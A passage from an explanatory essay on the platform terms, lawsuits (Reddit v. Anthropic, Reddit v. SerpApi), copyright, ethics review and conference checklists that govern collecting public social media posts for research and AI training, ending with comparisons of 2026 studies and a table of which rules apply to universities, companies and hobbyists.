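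X's documents are not entirely consistent. Its policy allows a developer to give each user up to 500 full posts or profiles a day, but the limit is 50,000 on a page that summarises the rules. Vidonne notes that the June 2025 ban covers training a "foundation or frontier model", which suggests large general-purpose models, but the summary page rules out using X data to train any machine-learning model except Grok. A student who trains a small spam filter might comply with the first wording and break the second, so the safe course is to ask X.

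X also forbids developers to infer a user's health, politics, religion or sexuality, though it may allow aggregate figures that can't be traced to individuals. Developers need a user's express consent to link an account to a person's identity outside X, unless they rely on public information or on information the person gave them. As written, these rules protect American users more than most state privacy laws do. But only X can enforce them, and it has no duty to its users to do so. Its terms of service set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day, payable to X rather than to the users who wrote them.

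Reddit's API terms require anyone who wants to train AI on users' content to get permission from the rights holders, usually the users who wrote it. Reddit licensed that content to Google and OpenAI without asking each user, relying on the licence users had granted at sign-up. The permission requirement therefore gives users no say in Reddit's own deals.

In June 2025, the non-profit that develops Mastodon announced terms that would forbid AI training on the data of people who use its own servers. But other servers hold copies of the same posts, and someone who collects them there may never have dealt with the non-profit. Some servers answer only requests that carry a digital signature, which lets administrators identify and block the requester.

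All these terms also bind only those who accept them. X tells developers to make recipients agree to its rules before downloading anything. If a developer puts the file on Hugging Face without requiring this agreement, X can pursue the developer but will have trouble enforcing the contract against people who downloaded the file without agreeing to it.

### Reddit's case against Anthropic

Reddit is testing how far such terms reach in a lawsuit it filed in June 2025 against Anthropic, for allegedly scraping its forums to train Claude. Reddit accused Anthropic of breaking Reddit's user agreement, interfering with its servers and its contracts with users, profiting unjustly and competing unfairly. Unlike most suits against AI companies, this one didn't allege copyright infringement (Fortune, 2025).

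Anthropic responded that Reddit's lawsuit was really a copyright case. The US Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", a state-law claim that protects essentially the same rights as copyright, unless the claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind. If Anthropic is right, Reddit can't use a contract to control copying that copyright law might permit.

Judge Trina Thompson sided with Reddit on 30 March 2026 and sent the case back to a California state court. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), she found that every claim included an element that a copyright claim doesn't. The claim about interference with users' contracts, for example, concerned privacy rights that Reddit had promised its users, which copyright doesn't protect.

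Thompson wrote in the order that Anthropic was "contractually bound" by Reddit's user agreement, but she was deciding only which court should hear the case. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that her statements rest on Reddit's allegations, including some 100,000 visits by bots, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed agreement "an allegation of a bargain", but accepted that Reddit's agreement lets bots onto the site without letting them scrape it.

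Anthropic then raised preemption again in the state court. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) describes nearly two hours of argument on 12 August about whether to dismiss the claims. If the claims survive, Reddit will still have to prove them.

### The SerpApi case and earlier rulings

Reddit's other major suit concerns copies of its posts in Google's search results. Reddit says SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, got past the system Google uses to keep bots out, and that the AI search company Perplexity used the tool to gather excerpts for its answers. The suit relies mainly on a federal ban on circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. A Manhattan federal judge "largely declined to dismiss" the suit, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

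SerpApi and Perplexity argued that a barrier can't control access to pages that any human may read. The judge disagreed, comparing such a barrier to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) adds that the judge gave weight to Reddit's delete button, which helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility, and which scrapers undermine when they keep deleted posts. If other courts follow this reasoning, a page that anyone may read can still be closed to bots. Recording Bluesky's firehose would still be lawful under that reasoning, because Bluesky puts no barrier in the way.

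The judge did dismiss Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition as preempted. Thompson had reached the opposite result on the same kinds of claims in California, so the outcome may depend on where a platform sues and how it describes the harm.

Earlier rulings are just as hard to reconcile. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably doesn't break the main US anti-hacking law, but later that year a lower court found that the company doing the scraping, hiQ, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. In January 2024 a judge found that Meta's terms didn't prohibit a company called Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. That May, another judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, partly because X was trying to control copying of posts that belonged to its users.

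The objection in the X case is strong. A platform that can forbid all copying by contract gets something like a copyright in words it doesn't own, without the exceptions that copyright law makes for criticism or research. The objection is weaker when a platform enforces a promise to its users, such as respect for deletions. In its suits, Reddit seeks to enforce such promises, but it also claims the licence fees that Perplexity didn't pay, so the objection still partly applies. If Reddit wins damages, it has no obligation to share them with the people who wrote the posts.

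### Who owns a post

People generally own the copyright in posts that are original enough, and they give platforms a licence to use them. "Thanks!" is too short for copyright, but the judge in the SerpApi case thought that excerpts of several sentences could qualify. The licence usually lets the platform display posts and pass them to partners. X's also covers AI training and sublicensing without further payment, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Because such a licence isn't exclusive, the platform can't sue others for infringing the copyright in users' posts, which helps explain why Reddit relies on contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* reports that Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a group backed by large technology companies, still sees the Anthropic suit as a copyright action in disguise. Users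 can sue for infringement themselves, but in the US they first have to register their work, and few would do that for an ordinary post. A developer could also argue that training is fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, though Rijo notes that fair use is no defence to breach of contract.

### Why review boards often don't review public posts

US research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report of 1979, which followed the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report has three principles:

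- Respect for persons: people decide for themselves whether to take part, and those less able to decide get extra protection.
- Beneficence: researchers keep harm low and benefits high.
- Justice: the people who bear the risks of research should not be different from those who gain from it.

For a dataset of conversations, respect for persons favours asking posters for permission, or at least letting them refuse. Beneficence favours removing user IDs. Justice is the hardest principle to satisfy, because posters rarely share in the benefits.

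A university's institutional review board (IRB) applies these principles only if a project counts as research on human subjects. Under the federal rules, it does if researchers get information about a living person by intervening in the person's life or interacting with them, or if they use or generate "identifiable private information" about the person. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or that it would not become public.

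A researcher who copies the baker's reply doesn't interact with the baker, and the reply was open to everyone. Many boards therefore conclude that there is no human subject and nothing to review. In a 2017 survey of board members by Jessica Vitak and colleagues, most thought that researchers don't need informed consent to collect public data. Even when a board considers a project human-subjects research, the rules exempt some reuse of publicly available information.

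A researcher who copies a million posts without telling anyone may not need ethics review, but one who asks a user for permission may need it, because asking counts as interacting with a person. This result can be perverse, and review boards could reduce the problem by reviewing such requests very quickly.

The definition gives boards more discretion than they often use. Since a revision took effect in 2018, it has covered researchers who *generate* identifiable private information. A researcher who uses a model to label named accounts as depressed arguably does this, even if every post was public. Boards also have to consider what people could reasonably expect, and most Twitter users surveyed in 2016 hadn't known that researchers use tweets. A board could still reply that anyone who posts openly should expect to be read, but this is a fairer argument for using one post than for using ten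 years of posts.

The federal rules bind institutions that receive federal research money, and many universities apply them more widely. Hobbyists and companies using their own money generally need no review.

### Professional guidelines and conference checklists

Researchers have written guidelines for cases that boards don't review. The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) published the third version of its guidelines in 2019. Zimmer, who had identified the college in the Facebook data, was one of the editors. Instead of fixed rules, the guidelines contain questions for researchers to revisit at each stage of a study, from its design to the storage or destruction of its data. For instance, a team that can't ask a million people for consent before analysis can still ask the twenty whose posts it wants to quote. Under the guidelines, researchers should also take more care when the people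 concerned are more vulnerable.

AI conferences ask authors to submit checklists with their papers. The checklist at NeurIPS, one of the largest, covers licences, safeguards for risky data and approval by a review board. Under the conference's ethics guidelines, people who make datasets about real people should obtain explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. The Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conferences cover language technology, asks authors whether they checked their data for information that identifies people and what they did about it.

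| | AoIR guidelines | AI conference checklists |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers use them | Throughout a project | Mostly when submitting a paper |
| What they ask for | Judgement about a particular community | A short answer and a justification |
| Who checks | Nobody, unless a board or journal adopts them | Reviewers, who can refer a paper for ethics review |
| Effect of a bad answer | Usually none | The conference can demand changes or reject the paper |

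The AoIR guidelines are better suited than conference checklists to deciding whether to collect posts at all, because authors usually have the data by the time they fill in a checklist. Conferences have more power over researchers, who need publications, but a justified "no" is generally acceptable on a checklist, so "asking everyone was impractical" can be enough. The NeurIPS datasets track also expects authors to make their data available, though it accepts restricted access where necessary. Researchers who withhold posts to protect the people who wrote them therefore have to explain why others can't check the results.

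### What researchers release in 2026

Some researchers now do not release the text of the posts they study. For *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) studied 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, which are chatbots for social, emotional or romantic conversation. Most of the posts came from forums for teenagers. Their review board approved the study. They did not ask the posters for consent, which they considered impracticable at that scale and which would have meant contacting many minors about sensitive disclosures.

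They paraphrased every quotation and kept the collection on their institution's systems. They planned to release post IDs, code and instructions for sorting the posts, but not the text or the labels an AI model had assigned, such as emotional dependence or sexual use. They reasoned that a labelled collection would make it easier to profile individual adolescents.

Withholding the labels protects the teenagers less than it seems to. Anyone with the IDs can fetch the posts that are still up, and could recreate similar labels using the full model instructions included in the paper. Labelling all 1,628 posts cost the team $9.46. Deleting a post may not help, because the team took the posts from an outside archive of Reddit, which may still hold a copy. Giving the IDs only to approved researchers would have been safer and would still have let others check the findings.

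Wang, Reiter and colleagues (2026) collected 105,310 posts and comments about machine translation from Facebook, Reddit, Bluesky and Mastodon for *Beyond Accuracy*. They release neither the text nor user identifiers, so that nobody can trace the posters. They report totals and say they don't quote identifiable passages. Yet the paper prints several excerpts in quotation marks, some a full sentence long. If these are verbatim, a search might find the writers, though being linked to an opinion about translation software is unlikely to hurt them.

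This approach makes the results harder to check. An AI model sorted the posts by who wrote them, such as translators or AI developers. It was right for 82% of a test sample overall but only about 73% of the Facebook posts. Outsiders can't tell how much these errors affect the conclusions without seeing the posts. The team had to go through an access review to use Meta's research library, and it could similarly let other researchers examine the data under supervision.

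A year earlier, Lee and Joseph (2025) scraped more than three million user-created chatbot characters for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. They quoted only from characters with at least 50,000 interactions and treated the rest as semi-private, although anyone could open them. They publish no information about individual users and offer the data to other academics on request. The threshold is arbitrary, but it is a practical way to estimate whether a text was written for a wide audience. Anyone releasing microblog posts could set a similar threshold using views or reposts.

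These papers can't show how common such restraint is, and all three concern research on what people write, not training a chatbot to write like them. Both 2026 teams also sent the posts they withheld to a commercial AI model to be sorted. Berkane and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't train on such material by default, but one more company still received the teenagers' words.

### Which rules apply to whom

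The table assumes that each party collects public posts and publishes them as a dataset. "Company" means a large business that also trains a chatbot on the posts.

| | University team | Company | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's GDPR, where it applies | Yes, with some exceptions for research | Yes | Yes, because publication isn't a household use |
| US state privacy laws | Mostly exempt | Public posts are exempt, profiles inferred from them may not be | Usually too small |
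| India, mostly from May 2027 | Exempt if the research meets set standards | Only for what people didn't publish about themselves | As for a company |
| Brazil | Partly exempt, but still needs a legal ground | Yes, though often without consent | Yes, unless the use is purely private |
| South Korea | Can use pseudonymised data for research without consent | Yes, and its interest must clearly outweigh people's rights | Unclear for a private project |
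| X's developer terms | IDs only, with written approval | No training without X's permission | IDs, and a little full text |
| Reddit's terms | Permission needed | Permission needed, usually paid for | Permission needed |
| Bluesky's developer guidelines | Deletion on request, if the project counts as a service | The same | The same |
| Copyright | Fair use is easier to argue for non-commercial research | Fair use is disputed | Depends on the purpose |
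| Review board | Decides whether the project needs review | Usually none | None |
| Conference checklist | If it submits a paper | If it submits a paper | If they submit a paper |
| Who is most likely to object | The university, the platform or a conference | A regulator or the platform | The site that hosts the file |
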